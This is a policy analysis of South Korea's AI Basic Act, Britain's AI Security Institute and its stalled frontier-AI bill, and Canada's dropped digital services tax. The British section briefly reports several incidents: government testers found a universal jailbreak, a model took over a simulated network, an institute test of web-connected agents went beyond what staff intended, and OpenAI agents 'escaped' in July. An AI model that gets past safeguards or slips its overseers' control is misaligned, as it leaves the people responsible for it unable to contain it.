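| Notice | Providers of generative or high-impact AI | Telling users in advance that the product runs on AI | Fine |
| Labelling | Providers of generative AI | Marking output as AI-made | Order to correct it, then a fine |
| High-impact AI | Providers of AI that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in a listed field | Plans for managing risks and explaining results, user protection, human oversight, five years of records | Order to correct it, then a fine |
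| Frontier safety | Developers of models above a training compute threshold | Finding and reducing risks throughout the model's life, and sending the results to the minister | Order to correct it, then a fine |
| Local representative | Large foreign providers with no Korean office | Appointing someone in Korea to deal with the ministry | Fine |

Most AI output can carry either a label that people notice or one that only software can read. If a company chooses the second kind, it must also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the material. Deepfakes must always carry a label that viewers will recognise.

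The fields listed for high-impact AI include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear safety, police use of biometric data, hiring, lending, transport, public services and the assessment of schoolchildren, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The list is similar to the one Canada's minister proposed in 2023.

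A foreign company with no Korean office needs a local representative if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year. OpenAI opened a Seoul office in 2025, so the rule matters more for companies that serve Koreans entirely from abroad.

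### Which models cross the threshold

The frontier safety duties apply only to models that meet three conditions. Training must have taken at least 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's threshold and ten times the EU's. The model must also use the most advanced technology, and it must be likely to have a widespread and serious effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights.

Korean models fall well short of the first condition. SK Telecom's A.X K1, which the company released around the time the act took effect, shows by how much. It has 519 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only about 33 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. Its pre-training, the longest stage, ran through about 10 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that each token costs six calculations per active parameter, so the total is

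6 × (3.3 × 10^10) × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP,

or a fiftieth of the threshold. Later stages of training add to this, but not fifty times over.

Hardware is the main reason no Korean company has yet reached the Act's threshold of 10^26 calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 calculations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a long training run. A company with 10,000 of them would need more than nine months to reach the threshold, and one with 50,000 would need about two months. In October 2025 Nvidia promised to supply more than 260,000 newer and faster chips to the Korean government and a few large companies. The threshold could therefore apply to a Korean company within a few years, and the ministry would then have to regulate a developer that it had helped to build.

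Some American models probably meet the first condition already. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used several times 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released in 2025. Yet the government believed in January 2026 that no existing model qualified, according to a press summary in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Either officials doubted the estimates or they thought Grok did not meet both of the other conditions. The second explanation is hard to accept, because Grok has millions of users and has produced deepfakes of real people. Most other developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can't fully list the models that meet the first condition. Developers also get more out of the same compute every year, so a newer and better model may fall below the threshold.

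*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, recommends that Korea drop the threshold and test models once they are in use. Testing would be a better guide to how dangerous a model is, but it would require much more of the ministry.

The ministry's draft rules on frontier safety duties were still out for comment in August, seven months after the act took effect. BSA, an American software lobby whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, describes the draft in its submission, *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). A developer would have to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its first response within another seven days and, within 15 days, explain the cause and how it plans to prevent a repeat. California allows 15 days for the first report unless someone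 is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

On this point, Korea proposed to be stricter than the strictest American states. BSA wants the ministry to wait until a working group that it set up in March has finished reviewing the act. BSA's best argument is about the definition of an incident, which includes any actual infringement of "fundamental rights". Under the Korean constitution, these include privacy, property and the protection of a person's honour. Read literally, the definition could trigger the 24-hour deadline when a chatbot invents a scandal about a real person.

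BSA also objects to the treatment of companies that adapt someone else's model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a Korean firm adds 3 × 10^24 more. If the ministry counts that as a "substantial modification", the Korean firm takes on the full safety duties, including for stages of training that it never saw, while the original developer has none. This would give developers a reason to keep their training compute just below the threshold.

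### A fine worth less than a minute of sales

The highest fine under the act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. OpenAI took in roughly $13 billion in 2025, or about $20,000 every 49 seconds. A fine of 3 percent of global revenue, as in Canada's Bill C-34, would be $390 million for a company that size, almost 20,000 times the Korean maximum.

The ministry can also order a company to correct or stop a violation. Obeying the order could cost the company far more than the fine, for example if it had to take a feature offline, but the fine for ignoring the order is also limited to 30 million won. That fine alone would not make large companies obey, though most probably would because they also need Korean regulators' goodwill on privacy, tax and competition.

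For now, even this fine is mostly theoretical. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, until late January 2027 or later, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Officials have said they may extend it depending on international standards and market conditions, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. If they do, other countries' reluctance to regulate will have weakened a law Korea had already passed, a direct form of regulatory spillover.

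### Complaints from start-ups and rights groups

In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, 98 percent of AI start-ups had no system in place for complying with the act. Many feared the cost of labelling and did not know whether the high-impact rules applied to them. The government partly addressed these concerns. Besides the grace period, it opened a help desk, allowed invisible labels for most content, and exempted AI that companies use only internally. A company that already complies with certain other laws, such as the one on digital medical products, counts as meeting the matching duties in the AI act.

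Rights groups criticised the draft decree for defining high-impact AI too narrowly and delaying penalties, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The act let the cabinet add fields to the high-impact list, but the draft added none. Critics singled out the omission of surveillance systems, including those used in workplaces.

The government also reads the definition narrowly. According to Asia News Network, officials treat only fully automated systems as high-impact and said in January that no service in the country qualified, though level 4 self-driving cars, which need no driver within set areas, might qualify later. Under that reading, an AI tool that ranks job applicants for a manager to approve is probably exempt from the duties. Many AI systems in hospitals and banks also leave the final decision to a person.

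This is the part of the act that Korea could most easily enforce by itself. The ministry did not need American pressure to interpret away most of its effect, and Korean companies gained the most.

### What the Americans objected to

American trade associations opposed the act from early on. CCIA (2025), which represents Google, Amazon and Meta among others, objected in October to the transparency rules, the process for deciding what counts as high-impact, and the impact assessments. BSA asked for minor edits to be exempt from labelling. It also urged parliament to suspend companies' duties temporarily after the act took effect (MLex, *Software trade group urges South Korea to delay AI law's regulatory provisions*), and in December BSA (2025) pressed the ministry to do the same. The government kept the duties but suspended the fines, which gave the associations most of what they wanted.

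The US government's public complaints were mainly about Korean rules other than the AI Basic Act. In 2025 the US Trade Representative objected to Korea's limits on exporting map data and to proposals to make foreign video services pay Korean network operators. The Korean government had refused Google's requests for detailed map data in 2007 and 2016, citing the threat from North Korea. The US government also opposed bills that would put special competition duties on the largest online platforms, several of them American.

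The same items appear in the joint fact sheet of November 2025, which set out the tariff deal between Trump and Korea's new president, Lee Jae Myung. The two governments committed to treating American companies fairly in rules on network fees and online platforms, and to easing transfers of location data. The fact sheet does not mention the AI Basic Act. American officials may have raised it in private, but the platform and map rules affected much more money.

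Korea made concessions on those rules. The platform bills stalled during the tariff talks, and in February 2026 the government conditionally approved Google's map request. By contrast, the US Commerce Department's guide *South Korea AI Basic Act* treats the AI law as a routine compliance matter. It advises American firms to prepare Korean-language notices, check whether they need a representative and document their precautions. It calls the system flexible compared with the EU's "more prescriptive" model and describes Korea as still an attractive market.

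### The first ten months

Companies' main problem so far has been working out what the act means. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026), an article in a Korean technology daily, reports that the help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact AI. A law professor told the newspaper that the definition of a "significant impact" was open to interpretation and belonged in binding law. By then the ministry was revising its guidelines on the question, according to *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (서울신문, 2026).

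There is no public record of a fine under the act, and no frontier developer has announced that it is leaving South Korea because of the law. OpenAI has said that South Korea has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States, so leaving would cost the company more than the country's size suggests.

The first amendment passed at the end of December 2025, before the act was in force. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* reports that it includes a legal basis for AI research institutes and a larger role for the presidential AI committee. Another provision, in force since July, directs public bodies to give AI products priority in their purchasing. None of these changes adds to developers' duties.

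Members of parliament proposed nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One, from ten members led by Kim Sung-won of the conservative opposition, would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Another, from the governing Democratic Party, would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. A third would count AI that assigns or manages workers as high-impact. Others would relax the labelling rules, for instance when AI only corrects the colours of a photograph. None of the nine had become law by early August.

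Ministers want AI development to be both safer and faster. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister in charge of science, argued in September that a leading country can choose to slow down but that one still catching up has different interests. He wanted South Korea to speed up research while putting effective safeguards in place (박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*). For 2027, his ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1, according to figures obtained by a member of parliament (박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*).

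### Why the act survived

Part of the answer could be that South Korea is harder to pressure than Canada. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that AI processors need to work at full speed. The only other large producer is Micron, an American company. A halt in Korean deliveries would delay nearly every large data centre in the United States.

But the threat would be hard to carry out, because it would hurt two of Korea's most important companies at least as much as their customers. Both also run chip factories in China that depend on American licences for equipment. When Seoul did use its position in chips, it was to get better terms for chips. In the November 2025 deal it won a promise that any American tariffs on its semiconductors would be no worse than those on a comparable competitor. Seoul gave way on maps and platforms despite its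 memory industry, so that industry probably did not save the AI act either.

Korea's AI developers also gave politicians a reason to pass a law full of subsidies and gave the ministry a reason to keep the duties light. They offer Koreans an alternative, though a weaker one, if a foreign company withdraws its model. These effects make a mild law more likely, but they don't show that Korea could defend a strict one.

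The lack of enforcement explains why the first year has been quiet. Amazon's cloud division belongs to the lobby that had asked for a suspension, but by October it was praising Korea's approach of guidance before punishment as a reference for other countries (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). This is good evidence that the act has not hurt.

The law's mildness is the better explanation, though, because it would still hold after the grace period. If the ministry enforced every article in 2027, a frontier developer would add labels and notices for Korean users, answer the ministry's questions and send it a risk assessment much like the one it already publishes for California. Complying would cost far too little to make the developer leave, and the US government would have little to gain from fighting the law.

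Companies would find the 24-hour reporting rule and Kim's bill harder to accept. Reporting would still take little work, but it would alert Korean officials early to failures that a company might prefer to investigate quietly first. State designation of dangerous models could restrict companies much more if it included the power to keep those models off the market.

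## Britain's AI Security Institute and its plans for a law

Britain has no equivalent of South Korea's act. Staff at its government laboratory, the AI Security Institute, have tested many of the strongest American models before release because the developers agreed to let them. Ministers once planned to back this work with a law, but by December 2026 they were arguing that Britain could lose access to the models if it passed one. Britain's approach now depends on expertise giving it influence over developers it has no power to command.

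### From Bletchley to the AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models in April 2023. That November, Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Leading developers agreed there to let governments test their models before release, and Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The AI minister described the institute as the first body of its kind in the world in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026).

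The institute's access to models was patchy at first. Computer Weekly reported before the 2024 election that MPs were worried by claims that it could not get some of the models promised at Bletchley. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

Labour won the election in July 2024 and renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime and leave aside bias and free speech, two subjects the Trump administration disliked. The institute's scientists had already been working mostly on weapons and hacking, so the new name probably changed the US government's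 view of the institute more than it changed their work.

In 2025 the institute put its budget at £66 million a year, more than twice the total that Canada's strategy sets aside for its own institute. It has more than 100 technical specialists. The latest Budget adds £500 million, but that money also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

### What testing by agreement yields

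A developer gives the institute a model before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off so that testers can see what the model can do without them. The testers report to the developer and brief the rest of the government. They publish some results but withhold details that would help an attacker or expose trade secrets. They do not certify models as safe, and they cannot block a release.

In April 2026, for example, the institute evaluated Anthropic's Mythos. One test used a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, completing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The network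 also had no active defenders, so the test could not show how Mythos would do against a well-guarded company.

Even so, the government got an outside check on a claim that Anthropic had an interest in making, since calling a model "too dangerous to release" also advertises it. Such findings go out of date quickly. According to Narayan's statement, the length of hacking tasks that models can reliably complete doubles every five months, or grows a little over fivefold a year. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by December two OpenAI tools had beaten the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours.

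Anthropic had already restricted Mythos, so the test did not change what the company did. Better evidence of influence comes from 2025, when Anthropic said that British and American government testers had found a "universal jailbreak", a reusable trick for getting past a model's filters. The company rebuilt part of its safeguards as a result. OpenAI also fixed flaws that the institute reported. No law required either company to make these changes, but both had good reason to want the flaws found before criminals did.

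In the summer of 2026, one of the institute's own tests, which deliberately gave AI agents internet access, went beyond what staff had intended. They stopped the work, investigated and published the results.

### When a company does not hand over a model

In September 2026 the arrangement broke down for a few weeks. For the first time, Anthropic released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month the White House asked to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic then held back a second model, according to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

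Britain had no legal answer to this. It can test a model after release, but by then the public already has it, and an ordinary customer account gives access only to the version with filters on. If the developer has published the weights, testers can examine the whole model, but nobody can recall it. Testers cannot reach a model that a company uses only internally. Ministers can complain, refuse to buy the product or appeal to Washington.

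Britain appealed to Washington. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government had worked with the labs and the US government "to retain access", and that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The White House had withdrawn its request by then, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

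The institute's reputation probably helped, since developers had found its tests useful and Washington had little to gain from stopping them permanently. But the White House made both decisions. If a British law had required tests before a model went on sale in Britain, the companies could have followed the White House's request only by delaying their British launch. Because the request was not an order, they could also have declined it, citing the British law.

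The institute's expertise has given it much more influence over its own government. On 29 November it wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister earlier in the year, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The next day Burnham read the passage to a committee of senior MPs and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The transcript is in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

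### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned laws, repeated the promise without naming a bill. In November Kyle said that legislation the following year would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and give the institute more independence. The government also told MPs that it would shortly consult on the bill and establish the institute in law (SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*), but the consultation never appeared.

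The plan was modest, since it mostly asked companies to keep promises they had already made. Its supporters also thought existing regulators could not cope alone. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, written while officials were still drafting the bill, found that many regulators lacked money, powers and technical knowledge.

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, citing Labour sources who said the government did not want to diverge from Trump or make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June the plan had become a larger bill that would also settle a bitter dispute over whether developers could train models on British artists' work without permission, which delayed it by at least another year. Canada had similarly slowed its AI bill by tying it to privacy reform.

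American investment made a bill even more awkward. During Trump's state visit in September 2025 the two governments signed a Tech Prosperity Deal, and American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain, £22 billion of it from Microsoft. No published document makes that investment depend on dropping the bill, so the case for a link rests on the timing and on unnamed sources. Britain held back the bill, but Washington still suspended the deal in December 2025 over other complaints, including food standards and Britain's digital services tax.

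A government witness also gave a parliamentary committee a reason of principle, saying that the state should first build its own expertise and that "static forms of regulation" might not suit what was coming (UK Parliament). This is a fair objection to writing detailed technical tests into a statute, but a simple duty to give testers access would not become outdated in the same way.

### The position in December 2026

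The escape of OpenAI's agents in July revived the question. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic while chairing a public research funder (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Twelve days later a government spokesperson conceded that existing law might not always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

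So far that has meant the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten the rules for hospitals, energy and water companies, data centres and IT contractors, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Britain could enforce these rules whether or not the US government agrees with them.

An amendment of 19 October could go further, though accounts of it differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn from AI security incidents, with detailed rules to come later. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Both may be right, because a broadly worded power can have a narrow purpose. How much of the power ministers use will depend on the later rules.

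The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) calls for much more. It says the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI and identifies ten gaps, including the lack of powers to obtain models, make companies report incidents and halt a release. The committee also wants controls on how developers train models and use them internally.

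The government plans to seek international agreement before any dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles, including openness about risks and checks by independent experts. Burnham hopes to turn the principles into a "Manchester Compact" during the G20 presidency.

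On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a law could mean Britain "lost access to the frontier models". He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, Constantin reports, although the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had just called for such testing to become the norm. Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

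Reynolds is right that a British law cannot make AI safe everywhere. That does not refute the narrower claim by Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

### The order to Apple

Britain has tried to force an American technology company to give access to data, and the result helps explain ministers' caution. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary order a company to make sure it can hand over users' data when served with a warrant. The order can bind companies abroad, and the company is not allowed to reveal it.

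In January 2025 the Home Office served such an order on Apple, and the Washington Post disclosed it on 7 February. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts a user's cloud backups, photos and notes so that only the user's own devices can unlock them. Apple cannot read this data, so it cannot give the police readable copies. The order reportedly covered users worldwide, including Americans.

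Apple did not build a way in. On 21 February it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. It also challenged the order at the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal rejected the Home Office's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

Trump compared the order to something China would do. Tulsi Gabbard, then his director of national intelligence, had lawyers examine whether the order broke an agreement that bars Britain from targeting Americans' data. Two members of Congress urged her to reconsider sharing intelligence with Britain if it did not back down. In August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. In September, according to the Financial Times, the Home Office issued a new order limited to British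 users. Apple was still withholding the setting in Britain when the new order became public.

So Britain limited its demand to users at home. Apple's withdrawal gave the Home Office part of what it wanted, because without the encryption setting Apple holds the keys to British users' backups and can comply with a warrant. It also left those users less protected against hackers. By contrast, the government would gain nothing if a developer withdrew a frontier model.

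The case is a poor guide to how Washington would react to a testing law. American politicians objected above all to a foreign government reading Americans' data, and a duty to test models before they go on sale in Britain would not affect Americans. Smith reads the cyber amendment as giving a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, and such a power would be much more likely to provoke the same reaction.

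### Would binding rules have driven the companies away?

Developers would be unlikely to leave over a testing duty alone. For the invented developer in the first section, a three-month delay in one country cost a tenth of the yearly profit it made there. Burnham told MPs that some people in the labs now think intervention is needed.

The warning about driving companies away is convincing for rules on training and internal use. The risk is greater with these rules because they would bind Google DeepMind and hardly any of its rivals, and DeepMind's American parent could move the work to California.

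Officials also worry that the institute could lose its early access if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin repeats. Companies may well be franker with testers who cannot punish them. The campaign group ControlAI proposes making the institute itself the regulator, which would make this problem worse. A research group cited in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* proposes a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. If that regulator were separate from the institute, the testers could stay out of enforcement. Britain already separates the two roles in aviation, where one body investigates crashes without assigning blame and another enforces the rules.

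The most damaging move Washington could make against Britain would be to cut off its access to frontier models, because the government needs them for its own defence. Two pilot programmes have used frontier AI to find and deal with 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. In November hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI.

Ministers had less reason to fear a cut-off in 2024, when Kyle was promising a bill and Joe Biden was still president. American developers already had to report safety tests to their own government. A British law would have required them to do what they had agreed to at Bletchley, so a company that left Britain over it would have been admitting that it did not intend to keep its promise.

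## Canada's digital services tax and American trade retaliation

British ministers delayed their AI bill partly because they feared how Washington would react. Canada has faced such a reaction to its tax on large digital companies. The Canadian government dropped the tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks because of it. It has since given up other digital rules, and by December 2026 it faced American tariffs and import bans introduced after it dropped the tax.

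### What the tax charged

The Digital Services Tax Act became law in June 2024. It charged 3 percent on what companies earned from Canadian users through online marketplaces, advertising, social media and the sale of user data. The tax applied only to companies with at least €750 million in worldwide revenue and more than C$20 million in covered Canadian revenue, and it exempted the first C$20 million. A company with C$1 billion in covered revenue therefore owed C$29.4 million. Because the tax fell on revenue, a company with a 10 percent profit margin would have lost almost a third of its profit on those sales, and a company making a loss would still have had to pay.

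The Canadian government announced the digital services tax in 2020 as a stopgap. It said it would prefer an international agreement, but that without the tax many large technology companies might pay no tax on what they earned from Canadians. When no agreement came, Parliament passed the tax and made it retroactive to the start of 2022. The first payment, due on 30 June 2025, covered three years, and American companies expected to owe about $2 billion.

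The law did not mention nationality, but most of the companies above the thresholds were American. The Canadian Press' *Carney says he won't backtrack on digital services tax, streamers' CanCon payments* (2026) names Amazon, Google, Meta, Uber and Airbnb. American opposition came from both parties. In August 2024 President Biden's trade representative asked for formal consultations under CUSMA, the first step towards an arbitration panel, but no panel ruled on the tax.

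### The last weekend of June 2025

In mid-June, Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne, who had sponsored Canada's AI bill as industry minister, was still saying that companies would have to pay the tax on time. On Friday 27 June, Trump announced on social media that he was ending all trade talks with Canada because of the tax and would set a new tariff within seven days. On Sunday 29 June, Department of Finance Canada announced in *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) that Canada would halt the next day's collection and repeal the law. In return, the two governments resumed talks, aiming for a deal by 21 July.

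Canada gave way so fast because the stakes were lopsided. Parliament's budget watchdog had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about $1 billion a year in American money. The United States imported almost $382 billion of Canadian goods in 2025. An extra tariff of little more than a quarter of one percent on all those goods would collect as much as the tax, and Trump was threatening far more than that. (American importers and shoppers pay much of any tariff, so Canada's own loss is smaller than the sum collected. But it falls on sawmills and car plants, which have nothing to do with online advertising.)

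### What the concession bought

Canada and the United States did not reach a deal by 21 July. On 1 August 2025 Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods that fall outside CUSMA to 35 percent (Connect2Canada, *Statement by Prime Minister Carney on Canada-U.S. trade*, 2025). Three weeks later Prime Minister Mark Carney made a second concession by withdrawing Canada's retaliatory tariffs on American goods that comply with CUSMA, but kept those on steel, aluminium and cars. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he hoped this would help prepare for the agreement's review. In October Trump ended the talks again, this time over a television advertisement that quoted Ronald Reagan.

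The US Supreme Court eventually struck down the 35 percent tariff. Trump had imposed it under an emergency law, on the grounds that Canada was letting fentanyl across the border, and the Court ruled that the law gave him no such power. The administration then turned to other trade laws. Hugh Stephens, a Canadian commentator on trade and copyright, concludes in *The CRTC Streaming Announcement, and CUSMA* that dropping the digital services tax "achieved absolutely nothing".

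That goes slightly too far. Most Canadian goods continued to enter the United States free of tariffs under CUSMA for another year, and Trump might have ended that exemption in July 2025 if Canada had collected the tax. But he had granted the exemption in March, when the tax was already law and in dispute, so at best Canada's concession protected an exemption it already had. Britain kept its own 2 percent digital services tax when it made a tariff deal with Washington in May 2025, which also suggests that Ottawa had a choice, although the Americans were still complaining about the British tax that December.

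### The streaming order

The next dispute was over the Online Streaming Act, a 2023 law that put services such as Netflix under Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC. In 2024 the CRTC ordered large foreign services to pay 5 percent of their Canadian revenue towards Canadian programmes. The services challenged the order in court, and the court suspended the payments. On 21 May 2026 the CRTC raised the figure to 15 percent for services earning more than C$100 million a year in Canada.

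The American ambassador called for Canada to rescind the CRTC's order on streaming companies, and the companies' trade association asked the cabinet to reconsider it. On 2 June the minister for Canada-US trade, Dominic LeBlanc, met the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in Washington to discuss the CUSMA review. The next day, thirteen days after the order, the government told the CRTC to reconsider it. Carney said the reason was the cost to consumers. His culture minister, Marc Miller, said only that American objections were not the sole reason, according to AP's *Canadian government tells regulator to back off on charging streamers like Netflix* (2026).

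The government instead promised the film and television industry C$600 million a year. Stephens calculates that the 15 percent charge on Netflix and its rivals would have raised about the same amount, so taxpayers will replace nearly all of that money.

In early June, Stephens thought Ottawa had learned from the digital services tax, because this time it had kept the law and could still use it to bargain. That soon looked less true. Appleton (2026) reports in *They Already Had Almost Everything* that on 17 July government lawyers told a court that the original 5 percent charge, which the foreign services had never paid, would be scrapped too.

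Neither concession helped with the CUSMA review. On 1 July the United States declined to extend the agreement for another 16 years. It remains in force until 2036 unless the three countries extend it or one of them leaves, and they will now review it every year.

### "Digital trade alignment"

On 20 July 2026, three days after the lawyers' letter, Trump ordered tariffs of 50 percent on nearly $20 billion of Canadian goods, about 5 percent of what the United States buys from Canada. He used Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which allows such tariffs against countries that discriminate against American trade. Unlike most of his earlier tariffs on Canada, these also applied to goods that comply with CUSMA. The stated reasons, none of which concerned digital law, were Canada's tariffs on American cars, its dairy rules and some provinces' refusal to stock American alcohol (de Guzman, 2026,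 *Trump Imposes 50% Tariff Hike on Canadian Goods*).

Digital law came up in the talks to avert the tariffs. On 18 August Trump announced a deal in principle and a three-day pause, and Greer wrote that the deal would include "digital trade alignment". Neither government explained the phrase. In *Digital Trade Alignment*, Geist expected formal promises not to bring back the tax or the streaming payments, and probably tighter limits on rules that keep data in Canada. He warned that turning a domestic decision into a trade commitment would make the decision hard for a later government to reverse.

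The talks collapsed late on 21 August and the tariffs began just after midnight. The two sides disagree about why the talks failed. Carney said the Americans had made demands on French-language culture, cars and Canada's freedom to sign trade deals with other countries. Greer replied that this went "far beyond anything we've discussed". Janice Charette, Canada's chief negotiator, later said in remarks quoted by Appleton that until the final session the Americans were asking Canada to drop its "discoverability" rules, which would require streaming services to display Canadian programmes prominently. They also wanted some say over future Canadian trade deals, though it was unclear whether that meant consultation or a veto.

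Charette was in charge of the talks and spoke on the record, so her account of what the Americans asked for is credible. It does not show that discoverability caused the deal to collapse, and Canada's ambassador to Washington has said that no single issue did. In an interview aired five days after the collapse, Greer called the subject "the farthest thing from a red line". LeBlanc then welcomed an American promise not to take trade action over measures that promote French and Canadian culture, according to CSCB's *LeBlanc welcomes U.S. decision 'withdrawing positions' on language, culture*.

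Discoverability is the one digital rule in this dispute that Ottawa refused to give up. The rule survived, though the CRTC has yet to put it into effect. In November a group that represents Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple raised discoverability again with US trade negotiators, along with copyright and the law on payments for news (Collins 2026, *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators*).

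### Trade relations in December 2026

On 8 September, Canada began retaliating dollar for dollar against the August tariffs, targeting more than 700 American products. The same day, Trump banned some Canadian goods outright and ordered $50 billion of Canadian products removed from the lists that federal agencies buy from, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on President Trump’s Response to Canada’s Continued Retaliation* (2026). He also threatened to double the tariff on Canadian cars, trucks and parts to 50 percent on 1 January 2027, but had not signed an order by early December.

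Relations have improved since the Democrats won the November elections. Charette now hopes for an interim deal, though she accepts that it may still include tariffs (The Canadian Press' *Trade negotiator says interim deal possible after U.S. midterms sent clear message* (2026)). The new Congress may try to cancel the Section 338 tariffs, but it would need enough votes to override a veto. It is much less likely to change the tariffs on steel and cars.

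In September an opposition leader said that dropping the tax and the streaming payments had gained nothing and asked Carney whether he would restore them, and Carney said no.

### What CUSMA lets a regulator demand

CUSMA remains in force for now, and chapter 19, on digital trade, would apply to a Canadian AI law.

The most relevant article, 19.16, bars each country from demanding the source code of another country's software, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of letting the software be sold or used. Source code is the program as programmers write it, and the chapter defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps taken to get a result. A regulator or court may still require the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided it protects the code from disclosure.

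Lawyers can read that exception narrowly or broadly. Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a fellow at the Law Commission of Canada, argues in the Canadian magazine Policy Options that it applies only after someone has complained of harm, so regulators cannot audit algorithms on a regular schedule. He wants Canada to negotiate the right to do so. But the words "inspection" and "examination" usually cover routine checks too, as they do in food safety. The word "specific" is less clear. It probably rules out a standing order for every company to hand over its code, but may well allow regulators to examine one named product.

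Article 19.12 bars a country from requiring companies to use or locate computers on its territory as a condition of doing business there. It has no public policy exception of its own, unlike the similar rule in the trans-Pacific trade agreement that Canada also belongs to.

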